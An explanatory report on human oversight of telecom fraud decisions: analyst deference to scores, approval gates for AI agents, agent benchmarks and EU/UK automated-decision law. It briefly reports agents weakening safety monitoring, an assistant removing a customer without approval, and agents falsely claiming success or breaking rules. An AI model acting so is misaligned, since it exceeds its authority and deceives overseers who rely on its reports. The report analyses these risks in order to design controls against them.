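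Suppose an analyst's first view is correct in 160 of 200 cases. After seeing the scores, the analyst corrects 20 of the 40 mistakes but changes 12 correct decisions to wrong ones. Overall accuracy improves, but the analyst has also reversed 7.5% of the correct first views. An operator that looked only at final accuracy would miss those 12 reversals.

The evidence supports using these designs to measure deference more than to prevent it. Hiding the score for every case would also slow analysts down. In the retail experiment, decisions averaged 79 seconds without the score and 51 with it. If those times applied to fraud alerts, hiding the score in a tenth of cases would add about 5% to the average decision time and still let the operator measure how far analysts defer to the score.

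A second reviewer can prevent wrongful actions but may also let more fraud through. Suppose two analysts each miss 15% of frauds and wrongly act against 3% of honest customers. If their mistakes are independent and both must approve a suspension, they wrongly suspend only 0.09% of honest customers but miss about 28% of frauds. Requiring the second approval may be worthwhile before terminating an account, especially if a hold has already stopped the losses, but may be a poor choice before briefly barring international calls.

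The two analysts' mistakes will not be fully independent, because both see the same records and perhaps the same misleading score. The second analyst should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer. The software should choose the second analyst, because a bribed employee could otherwise pick an accomplice.

Having two analysts review the same case can also show whether they apply the same standard. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the 2021 experiment, kappa was 0.41 when analysts saw only the purchase details and −0.02 when they also saw the score. This is weak evidence that scores reduce agreement, because each condition had only about 25 shared purchases. An operator could collect much more data by giving two analysts the same case once or twice a day.

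### How verdicts train the next detector

Analysts' decisions also affect customers they never review, because operators use those decisions to train and adjust their detectors. AT&T had a tool that looked for customers who had signed up again under another identity after being disconnected for not paying. Becker and colleagues explain that investigators worked through the tool's list of suspects, phoned them and ran background checks. By the end of the day, the statisticians had labelled cases they could use to improve the tool.

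Careless approval corrupts these labels. Suppose analysts approve 97% of 1,000 proposed bars without much thought, and only 150 of the customers are fraudsters. The operator's records will then list 970 customers as fraudsters, though about 825 of them are honest. A manager who trusts those records will think the detector's precision is 97% when it is 15%. A model trained on those records will learn to treat honest customers' calling patterns as signs of fraud, and may flag more people like them.

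Even careful analysts can label only the cases they see. In the retail experiment, analysts usually saw purchases with mid-range scores. The software approved or declined the rest, apart from a small share that the retailer's own rules sent to analysts. If the software approves a fraudulent purchase, the cardholder may later report it, which corrects the record. Wrongly declined purchases, like the wrongful suspensions discussed earlier, may go undetected.

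Telecom operators have a similar blind spot. Becker and colleagues describe customers' bills as a useful safety net, because people complain when they find calls they did not make. These complaints helped AT&T estimate how much fraud its system had missed. But the bill arrives up to a month later, and some customers never read it. In subscription fraud, the person receiving the bill made the calls and has no reason to report them.

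To find such mistakes, an operator needs to review the sample described earlier, which includes cases at every score as well as automatic blocks. A purely random sample would be an inefficient way to find missed fraud. In the earlier example of a million lines, the detector missed 100 frauds among about 989,000 unflagged lines, so reviewing 1,000 of those lines at random would probably find none.

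The operator can instead sample more heavily where missed fraud is more likely, then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 10,000 lines scored just below the alert threshold, and analysts review 500 of them, chosen at random. Each reviewed line represents 20. If three turn out to be fraudulent, the best estimate is 60 missed frauds in that group. The 95% range is wide, roughly 12 to 175, but repeated samples will narrow it. The operator should also sample a few lines that scored much lower, in case the detector rates a new kind of fraud as entirely normal.

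For the same reason, the operator should give each sampled line a weight of 20 when retraining the model. Otherwise the model will learn from a set of cases with too many near-threshold lines and too few ordinary ones.

The sample corrects the blind spot only if its labels are more accurate than the ones they replace. Analysts should review the sampled lines without seeing the score, have time to gather evidence and be able to mark a case as uncertain. For automatic blocks, they should try to contact the customer. For unflagged lines, they can often wait to see whether the customer pays the bill, which avoids questioning a customer who isn't under suspicion. The first look at 500 lines would take 50 hours at six minutes each, so the operator needs to set that time aside before analysts spend it on the alert queue.

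## Building the approval step into software and AI agents

Analysts' review protects customers only if the software cannot act without their approval. Suppose an operator's policy requires a person to approve every bar on a line, but its detector has network credentials that let it bar any line by itself. One faulty rule could then cut off thousands of customers before an analyst sees a single case. An approval gate is a software control that prevents this by blocking each account action until a valid approval exists.

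### From proposal to action

The detector, or an AI agent investigating the alert, needs to read call records, account notes and past cases and to submit proposals, but it does not need to change anything else. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing with a similar restriction. Its agents can read logs and documentation freely, but they need the user's confirmation each time they submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

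A proposal should name the account, the exact action, its duration and the evidence. For the furniture importer, the proposal might be to bar outgoing international calls for four hours because of 12 calls to Vietnam since 18:40, with links to the call records. If the analyst approved a proposal to "restrict the account", the software would still have to choose the restriction. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, point out that an AI system's final action can differ from the request or plan behind it, so the analyst should approve the final action with every detail filled in.

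The software can tie the approval to that version by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the proposal. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a design, not yet fully built, in which the reviewer's phone shows a summary of the action and the reviewer signs the hash with a passkey, a login key held on their device. The signature covers one action, so nobody can reuse it for another.

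The agent never holds the reviewer's key, which is used to sign approvals. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. If the system accepts only a reviewer's signature as permission, an agent that misreads an instruction this way still cannot bar a customer's line.

A separate service, with its own credentials, then changes the account. Before doing so, it checks that the reviewer had the authority to approve the action, that the proposal has not changed and that the approval is still valid. In Wu and colleagues' design, missing, outdated or conflicting evidence also prevents the action.

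An approval in that design leads to a grant that works only once. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant for a test transfer, and exactly one succeeded. Without such a rule, a delayed retry could bar the importer's calls again after the analyst had lifted the bar. The test kept all grants in one computer's memory, and an operator with separate billing and network systems would find it harder to guarantee that each grant works only once.

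The gate should also log every proposal, including the rejected ones. In Ganesan's design, each log entry contains a hash of the one before, so a later change or deletion would be visible. An administrator could still switch the logging off, but that would leave a gap in the log. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which reproduces part of a US security standard, says that staff who manage access controls should not also manage the audit function.

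The service can require signatures from two people before a termination. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces another part of the standard, suggests rotating the signing duty to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response.

An approval step is useless if something can bypass it, such as an old overnight program that can still suspend lines. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot rule out such bypasses or guarantee that the evidence is true. An operator can at least try to bar a test line with the detector's credentials and confirm that the attempt fails.

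### One proposal from start to finish

With a gate in place, the importer's Friday evening might go like this:

| Time | State | What happens | Can the importer call Vietnam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:06 | Proposed | An AI agent proposes barring international calls for 12 hours | Yes |
| 19:50 | Approved | The analyst shortens the bar to four hours and signs the new version, which is valid for ten minutes | Yes |
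| 19:52 | Executed | The service records the line's current settings, bars the calls and marks the approval as used | No |
| 20:30 | Reversed | The manager explains the calls, and the analyst has the service restore the earlier setting | Yes |
| 23:52 | Expired | The bar would have ended now if nobody had lifted or extended it | Yes |

The approval has its own time limit because the facts can change. If a network fault had delayed the bar until 20:15, the approval would have expired at 20:00 and the analyst would have had to look at the case again, since the manager might have rung by then.

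The service records the old settings so that it can restore them exactly. If the importer had already chosen to bar premium numbers, a reversal that allowed all calls would remove that protection.

Once staff lift a bar, it also has to stay lifted, unlike at O2, which unlocked Sam's account repeatedly. The system in the Lucent patent by Baulier and colleagues compares each new recommendation with earlier ones for the same case and ignores repeats. An operator could go further and require new evidence before the software proposes the same bar again. The exemption from further bars should cover only activity the customer has explained, so calls to the port agent should not trigger another bar that evening, but 50 calls to premium numbers in Somalia should.

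### When no reviewer answers

If the software proposes an action on a Friday, nobody might look at it until Monday, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens to unanswered proposals. If the software is allowed to terminate an account after an hour without an answer, the operator doesn't really require approval for terminations, because a missing answer only delays them by an hour.

The earlier comparison of fraud losses with the cost of a mistake suggests defaults like these:

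| Proposed action | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a handset order | Keep the order pending and ask for more proof of identity | An honest customer can still get the handset |
| Delay a SIM change | Keep the old SIM working, and let the customer prove their identity in a shop | A thief could empty a bank account, but someone who has lost their phone cannot wait for days |
| Bar international calls | Start a short hold if losses could mount quickly; otherwise do nothing | The customer can still make local calls |
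| Suspend the whole line | Use a narrower bar if it would stop the loss; otherwise call a senior employee | The customer could lose work and login codes |
| Terminate the account | Do nothing | A hold can stop the fraud, and the customer might never get the number back |

ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber agency wrote with its international partners, calls for human approval of any action that has a high impact or is difficult to reverse, according to TechInformed. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident that August in which an AI assistant, while using a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user, also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

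Fraudsters could exploit any fixed default for unanswered proposals by triggering hundreds of alerts from cheap prepaid lines. If the proposals lapse, the real fraud continues while analysts work through the decoys. If they turn into holds, honest customers caught in the backlog lose service. A sudden backlog should therefore trigger a call for more reviewers.

When a hold starts because nobody answered, no one has approved that particular hold. Someone with the authority to allow such holds should therefore approve the rule that triggers them beforehand.

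### Standing approvals and their limits

With a standing approval, people approve a narrow rule in advance and the software acts on every case that fits it. The Lucent patent, filed in 1999, already described this approach. Each rule has a condition and a list of measures, and each measure has a flag that determines whether the software carries it out automatically. For example, if more than a quarter of a group of calls used call forwarding, the software could switch off call forwarding and leave the rest of the customer's service alone.

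A flag alone does not limit how often or for how long the software acts. Ganesan proposes a signed "mandate" that names the agent, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, the second agent's mandate can only be narrower.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order for applying such rules. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. An operator could forbid automatic terminations and any block on emergency calls. Wu and colleagues add that everyday rules should be able to tighten these basic limits but not loosen them.

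Suppose a fraud manager approves a rule for one weekend. If a business line makes ten or more calls in an hour to numbers on the operator's fraud list, the software may bar its international and premium calls for up to two hours. The importer's calls would not trigger the rule unless the port agent's number was on the list. If fraudsters hacked the importer's PBX and dialled known premium numbers, the software would stop most of the loss without waiting for an analyst.

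A cap limits the damage if the rule is wrong. If the software can bar at most 15 lines in any hour, for no more than two hours each, it could never have more than 30 lines barred at once. If all 30 belonged to honest customers, the harm would be $1,800 an hour at the earlier price of $1 a minute per line. Without a cap, a bad update to the fraud list could bar every business that called its own bank.

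The cap should be well above the normal rate. If the rule leads to an average of six bars an hour and frauds occur independently, chance alone would push the hourly number above 15 about once in 12 weeks. Real fraud often comes in waves, so the software would reach the cap more often, sometimes in the middle of an attack. It should then send further cases to an employee on call, who can raise the cap if the bars are justified. Separate caps for different rules would make it harder for fraudsters to use up every cap with decoys.

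The rule in this example expires on Monday morning, when the analysts return. Anyone renewing it should first check a sample of the weekend's bars. Entries on lists of blocked numbers should also expire, because the numbers may pass to honest customers. Subex's *Fraud Management System*, a vendor's product page, says that entries on its lists can expire automatically, which reduces false positives.

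The operator also needs a stop switch. ASD (2026) recommends a way to interrupt or halt AI agents. The switch should act on the service that changes accounts, because a faulty agent may not respond to a message telling it to stop. It should block new automatic actions but still let staff reverse earlier ones. If the log records which rule caused each bar, staff can lift all the bars caused by a faulty rule at once.

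Someone may press the switch just as a bar on a customer's account is about to start. Wu and colleagues ran 100 tests in which one process revoked a grant while another tried to use it, and every test ended in a valid final state. Staff need to be sure of the final state so they know whether the customer still needs help.

Even with all these limits, a standing approval is a form of programme oversight, not case-by-case approval.

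### AI agents sold to operators

Vendors now sell AI agents that investigate fraud alerts, but they differ in how they describe the human role. Mobileum's *Agentic AI for Risk Management* says its fraud agent explains alerts and guides the next steps. It promises an audit trail and a "human-in-the-loop for all critical actions", but does not define "critical", so it is unclear whether a two-hour bar on international calls would count.

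Subex's *AI in Fraud Management* describes agents that carry out "critical actions such as blocking transactions" themselves. They can also place temporary blocks or require extra identity checks, within guardrails set by the operator's fraud experts. Subex expects agents eventually to handle day-to-day decisions under human supervision. This amounts to standing approval for the agents' actions, but Subex does not mention a cap on blocks or a stop switch. ASD (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks, which would rule out many of these blocks.

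These are the companies' own claims. Subex advertises investigations that are more than ten times faster, but does not name an operator on its product page that measured the improvement. Neither vendor reports on its pages how often its agents' decisions led to wrongful actions.

Operators publish more results about blocked calls. El Español's *Telefónica bloquea 400.000 llamadas fraudulentas al día más y acumula 241 millones* (2026) reports that Telefónica has blocked 241 million fraudulent calls since March 2025, an average of about 400,000 a day. Rojo's *‘Llamadas Spam’ se convierte en la funcionalidad más rápidamente adoptada* (2026) reports that customers of Telefónica's Movistar brand have turned on spam-call blocking for 1.2 million lines. These customers give a kind of standing approval for blocking on their own lines, but the callers it affects have not agreed to it. These figures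 count calls and lines, so they do not show how well AI agents choose whom to suspend.

Telefónica's stated approach to suspicious account activity is more cautious. NodoZone's *Cómo detecta Telefónica posibles fraudes en telecomunicaciones* (2026) says that specialists need to review an alert and its history before deciding on protective measures, and that some decisions need their judgement. It gives no results.

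An operator considering one of these products can learn more from the agent's access rights than from the phrase "human in the loop". If the agent's credentials allow it to suspend a line, the approval requirement holds only if the agent follows its instructions.

### How reliably agents handle account tasks

The best-known telecom test of AI agents covers customer support. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had language models help a simulated customer with 114 problems, such as a phone with no service or no mobile data. The model could look up and change the customer's account, and had to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the problems at the first attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%.

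The best two models have since scored 99.1% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, equivalent to failing one task in 114. An agent that did equally well at real account changes would still get about 90 of every 10,000 wrong.

The test is weak evidence about fraud decisions, though. Its database has four customers and nine lines, and the simulated customer really wants help, whereas a fraud agent has to decide whether the customer is lying. The telecom test also checks only whether the problem is fixed at the end, so a model can pass even if it broke a rule along the way.

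Models do much worse when they have to find the right rule in a large set of company documents. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) created a test of this based on customer support at a financial company. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports published scores of about 25% for leading models, and a best score of only about 40% even when the testers gave them the relevant documents. Scores have improved since, but the best model on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* still scores only 51.3%. A telecom operator also has a large collection of rules, covering identity checks, refunds and vulnerable customers, so this result may be a better guide to fraud work than the 99.1%.

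An average score also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. A model that scores 50% might solve the same half of the tasks every time, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each one. The second kind of model would solve a given task four times in a row only about 6% of the time. The operator could safely give the consistent model the tasks it always solves, but would need to check everything the other one did.

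The tests can be faulty. *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems, such as errors in the answer key, in 24 of the 50 tasks in a related test. *Bank-World* (2026) is closer to a fraud team's work. In some of its tasks, a simulated manager can grant or deny an agent's requests through an approval queue, and the agent gets full credit only if it meets every requirement that applies. An operator could build a similar test from its own closed fraud cases, including false alarms like the importer's.

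### How a case summary can steer the reviewer

An agent that investigates a case usually writes the summary that the reviewer reads. It could describe the importer's evening calls as "12 calls to a high-risk country outside office hours, a pattern typical of a hacked PBX" or as "12 calls from two desks to one port agent, by a firm that imports furniture". Both summaries are true, but an analyst who reads only the first is much more likely to approve a bar, especially because reviewers readily defer to software.

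Summaries can also be false. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" to mean that an agent completes a task but breaks a rule or makes claims its data does not support. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) cites an estimate that 27% to 78% of the successes on the original τ-bench, a customer service test, involved procedural violations. It also studies agents that report success when they have failed. A fraud agent with the same flaw might write "customer contacted, no answer" without calling anyone.

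Asking another language model to check the summary may not help. In that study, language models acting as judges systematically missed false reports of success, while a simple classifier trained to detect them worked well enough.

It is more reliable to take the key facts directly from the operator's systems. The phone system can show whether anyone rang the importer, and the call records can show which numbers the firm dialled. The approval screen should display these facts beside the summary and link each claim to its record. According to TechInformed, the Australian guidance similarly recommends that independent monitoring systems compare agents' reports with system logs.

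How operators train these agents could make the problem worse. Subex says its agents learn from investigators' approvals and overrides to refine their thresholds and procedures. If the same feedback also shaped the summaries, the software could learn to write whatever gets a bar approved. Operators can guard against this by scoring summaries on whether they match the records and include evidence in the customer's favour, and leaving approval rates out of the score.

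## Data protection law: when a fraud flag becomes an automated decision

In the EU, the main legal limit on letting software bar a customer's line by itself is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Britain kept the same rule after leaving the EU, but replaced it in February 2026 with a more permissive one.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

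Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is solely automated and has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

An alert waiting for an analyst does not meet these conditions, because nothing has happened to the customer yet. A suspension that starts automatically meets the first two, so whether it meets them all depends on how much it affects the customer.

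The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article's "right not to be subject" to such decisions as a prohibition, rather than a right people have to claim. An operator can therefore break the rule even if no customer objects.

One of three exceptions covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer. In their guidelines on Article 22, EU regulators read "necessary" narrowly and excluded cases where a less intrusive method would also be effective. An operator could argue that it cannot provide a phone service without stopping fraud quickly. If it has an analyst on duty, it therefore has a weak case for automatically suspending a line over a fraud that costs a few cents a minute, but a much stronger case for automatically barring premium calls when the fraud costs $700 a minute.

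Another exception covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, provided that the law also protects the people affected. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions fraud monitoring and prevention as an example. A recital cannot create an exception by itself, so the operator still needs a law that authorises the decision. The next section looks at telecom rules that might do so.

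The last exception is explicit consent, which is of little use against fraud because customers must be free to refuse or withdraw it, and fraudsters would do so.

An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the customer reach a person, give their side and contest the decision.

The GDPR protects people rather than companies. If the furniture importer is a limited company, barring its lines is a decision about the company, so Article 22 probably does not apply. A self-employed plumber is protected, even on the same business tariff. Most hacked office phone systems belong to organisations, so Article 22 is least likely to apply to this type of fraud, where automatic action makes the most financial sense.

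### The phone example that regulators removed

In October 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection regulators, published draft guidelines on automated decisions. The guidelines' examples of legal effects included a customer being automatically disconnected from their mobile service for breach of contract because they forgot to pay a bill before going on holiday.

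Industry objected. The final guidelines, from February 2018, omit the phone example but include the cancellation of a contract, so an operator that automatically terminates an account is still clearly making a decision with a legal effect.

Suspension is less clear, because the contract continues. The final guidelines still count an effect on someone's rights under a contract as a legal effect, and a suspended customer cannot use the service they are paying for. The regulators may have dropped the example because missing one bill seemed too trivial, or because they no longer thought every disconnection should count.

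A suspension with no legal effect can still count if it affects the customer in a similarly significant way. Under the guidelines, companies should consider whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. A two-hour bar on premium numbers would rarely have any of these effects, but a weekend without service could, especially if the customer needs the line for work or mobile money.

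### When a score is already a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

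The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that applicants could lose their protection if only the bank's refusal counted. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because the decision was the bank's.

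An operator that uses its own detector and analysts does not create the same gap, because it is responsible for both the score and the bar on the account. But the ruling makes it harder to argue that a score is only advice when staff nearly always follow it.

The operator can plausibly say that a person makes each decision if analysts check the call records and ring the customer before approving an alert, but the detector is effectively making the decisions if analysts approve most cases within seconds. A high approval rate alone does not show that the detector is deciding, since it may be reasonable when nearly all the alerts are correct.

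The ruling applies more directly to flags that operators pass to other companies. If an EU operator sends banks a risk score for each phone number, and a bank nearly always freezes accounts with a high score, the operator may itself be making an automated decision about the account holder. It would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22, even though the bank froze the account. The court did not say how strongly the bank must rely on the score, so an operator should at least find out what banks do with its flags. If a bank uses a score only to decide which customers to ring, the operator is much less likely to be making an automated decision.

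### Why two employees were not enough at Uber

The most useful cases about human review of fraud alerts involve Uber drivers. Like a telecom operator, Uber used software to detect suspected fraud and could cut people off from a service they relied on.

In the first case, four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts. WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers*, a summary of the March 2021 ruling, explains that when Uber's software detected possible fraud, two employees on its risk team had to agree before the company deactivated a driver. An Amsterdam court accepted this as human intervention, so it did not consider the decisions automated. It still ordered Uber to show two of the drivers the personal data behind the decisions, because Uber had not told them what they had supposedly done.

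The appeal court took a different view in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, says Uber described software with dozens of fraud rules, and internal protocols that required employees to consider other facts. But Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. It found that the three decisions were solely automated and broke Article 22. Uber had ended the drivers' contracts, so the decisions also had a legal effect.

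Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating the account. The court thought this made human intervention plausible and did not find that Uber had broken Article 22 in that case.

According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber claimed that its team in Kraków investigated every case by hand, but the court had no examples or figures showing that the team had talked to drivers after a temporary block and decided their cases based on those conversations.

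The two courts reached different conclusions about essentially the same process, mainly because the appeal court wanted proof that the process worked as Uber described. An operator that requires two signatures for each termination could lose for the same reason if it cannot show what the signatories did. Useful evidence would include notes of customer calls, records of the facts each analyst checked, and cases where an analyst rejected the software's proposal.

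Contacting the customer was strong evidence of real human involvement, but the ruling does not require it in every case. Suppose the furniture importer were a sole trader. The analyst's decision to bar its calls was hasty, but a person with the power to refuse the bar had considered evidence about this particular customer. That can be the meaningful human involvement Article 22 requires, even if the decision was wrong.

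### The 2026 fine and automatic holds

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

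The Dutch regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

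Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said few drivers had been affected, and that it had deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber said it had "discontinued" the policies years ago, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

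Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that the courts had not made a final decision. An appeal court could reduce or overturn the fine.

Uber's fine was about 1.85% of its 2025 turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). At the same rate, a telecom operator with a turnover of €10 billion would pay €185 million. But the regulator did not say how much of the fine was for automated decisions and how much was for poor information, so the suspensions for suspected fraud may account for only part of it.

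The regulator considered even Uber's temporary suspensions unlawful, which is the most important finding for telecom operators. These suspensions were much like a hold, since Uber could reverse them and says they were usually brief. An operator therefore cannot assume that a hold is too short to count as a decision.

The comparison with a phone line is imperfect because a suspended driver could earn nothing through Uber, while a customer who cannot call premium numbers for two hours may never notice. A short bar on certain calls is therefore much less likely to break Article 22 than a full suspension. But the effect depends on the customer, and a detector that uses only call records may not identify a line as belonging to a courier waiting for work.

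The law can also forbid a hold that is justified by the earlier cost formula. In the example given there, a hold was worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeded 4.8%. At that threshold, about 20 honest customers would be held for every fraudster. If the hold would seriously affect those customers, the operator cannot justify it just by showing that it saves money on average.

The operator could choose a bar narrow enough to have no significant effect, or have an analyst review each case before it acts. It could also rely on the contract exception if losses would mount before anyone could review the case, but it would then have to let customers reach someone who can lift the hold. The operator would struggle to show that it offers this safeguard if nobody can lift a Friday evening hold until Monday.

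### How much an operator has to explain

Customers can ask an operator for meaningful information about how a solely automated decision was made. In the 2023 appeal, Uber argued that giving drivers this information would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court accepted that Uber had an interest in secrecy but did not accept that this allowed it to withhold all explanation.

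Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, says the court wanted companies to disclose the factors they had considered and, in general terms, how much each had counted. The explanation had to be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. An operator could tell a customer that the main factor was a sudden series of long calls to premium numbers, without revealing how many calls trigger an alert.

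The court limited this right to solely automated decisions. An operator whose analysts carry out real reviews may therefore have to explain less about its software, although customers can still ask for their personal data. Metikoš criticises this limit because software can strongly influence a decision that a person formally makes, and prefers the Austrian regulator's approach, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

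In a later Court of Justice case, a mobile operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles used to produce the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

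The amount at stake was small, but an operator that rejects new customers automatically should expect to explain those decisions too. A customer refused over suspected subscription fraud has even more reason to want an explanation, because the operator may have mistaken them for someone who used their name.

### Britain's new rules

On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules still apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and still define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. But a company can now make most such decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards.

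The company must tell the customer about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask and let them contest the result. An operator can therefore suspend a line automatically and have a person review the case afterwards. In the EU, this would usually require one of the exceptions.

Stricter rules apply to particularly sensitive data, such as health data or a voiceprint used to identify someone. If an operator's software rejects a SIM change because the caller's voice does not match a stored voiceprint, and the rejection significantly affects the customer, the operator needs the customer's explicit consent or must meet a demanding public-interest test.

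Every company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and the 2025 Act created a new one for purposes such as preventing and detecting crime. A company that uses it does not have to weigh its own interests against the customer's, which makes it attractive to fraud teams. However, the Act does not allow companies to rely on it for significant decisions that are solely automated. An operator that wants to suspend lines automatically needs another legal basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which does require that balancing.

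Under the ICO's draft guidance, the regulator would judge human involvement partly by whether the reviewer considers the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Checking a sample of decisions does not count as human involvement in the rest. One example in the draft is a frozen bank account, which is closely comparable to a suspended phone line. Operators should check these tests against any final version before relying on them. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

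Under these tests, the sampling recommended earlier and other programme oversight would help an operator find mistakes but would not make its automatic suspensions human decisions. This matters less in Britain than in the EU, because a British operator can usually keep suspending accounts automatically if it adds the required safeguards.

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to an individual customer. Much depends on the facts, and courts have not settled every point.

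| What happens | Likely position in the EU | Likely position in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert and an analyst dismisses it | No significant decision | No significant decision |
| Software bars premium calls for two hours | Usually not significant enough for Article 22 | Usually not significant enough for the new rules |
| Software suspends a courier's whole line for a weekend | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Usually allowed with safeguards |
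| An analyst checks the evidence, then approves a suspension | Article 22 does not apply | The rules on solely automated decisions do not apply |
| An analyst approves every suspension without reading the case | Probably solely automated, so an exception is needed | Probably solely automated, so safeguards are needed |
| Software terminates the account | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Usually allowed with safeguards |
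| Software sends a score to a bank that nearly always acts on it | The score may itself be a decision | Unsettled; British courts can consider the SCHUFA ruling but need not follow it |

British operators could read the third and sixth rows as permission to automate more. They would still have to use personal data fairly, and they would need enough staff to handle customers' objections. If an operator suspends 10,000 lines a month and a fifth of the customers ask for a person to review the decision, staff would have to review 2,000 cases, which would take 200 hours a month at six minutes each.

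### The EU's proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It wanted to rewrite Article 22 to allow solely automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. It also wanted to clarify that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

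EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default for jobs, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Fraud teams would have gained most from the change to the contract exception. An operator can nearly always pay someone to review a suspension, so under the current strict reading of the exception it struggles to show that an automatic suspension is necessary.

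Member states objected to part of the plan. An early compromise among national governments in the Council dropped the rewrite of Article 22's basic structure, a change EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). An April note by the Council presidency, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but also kept the Commission's clarification about contracts as a recital. The presidency's May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), included similar wording.

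That clarification would help operators, because employing analysts would no longer be enough on its own to defeat their case. They would still have to show that the automatic suspension was necessary for the contract.

On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It can begin negotiations with Parliament once Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament did not yet have one on 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The current Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a new text and that text takes effect.

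### Whether the AI Act treats fraud detection as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including having competent people oversee them. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk. Ordinary telecom fraud detection is not on the list, so a system that looks for hacked phone systems or SIM boxes is probably not high-risk.

Two entries on the list come close to covering fraud detection. One covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. A fraud detector protects revenue and customers' money, and a network can usually operate safely without it. The entry would be more likely to apply if the same software also controlled whether the network stayed up.

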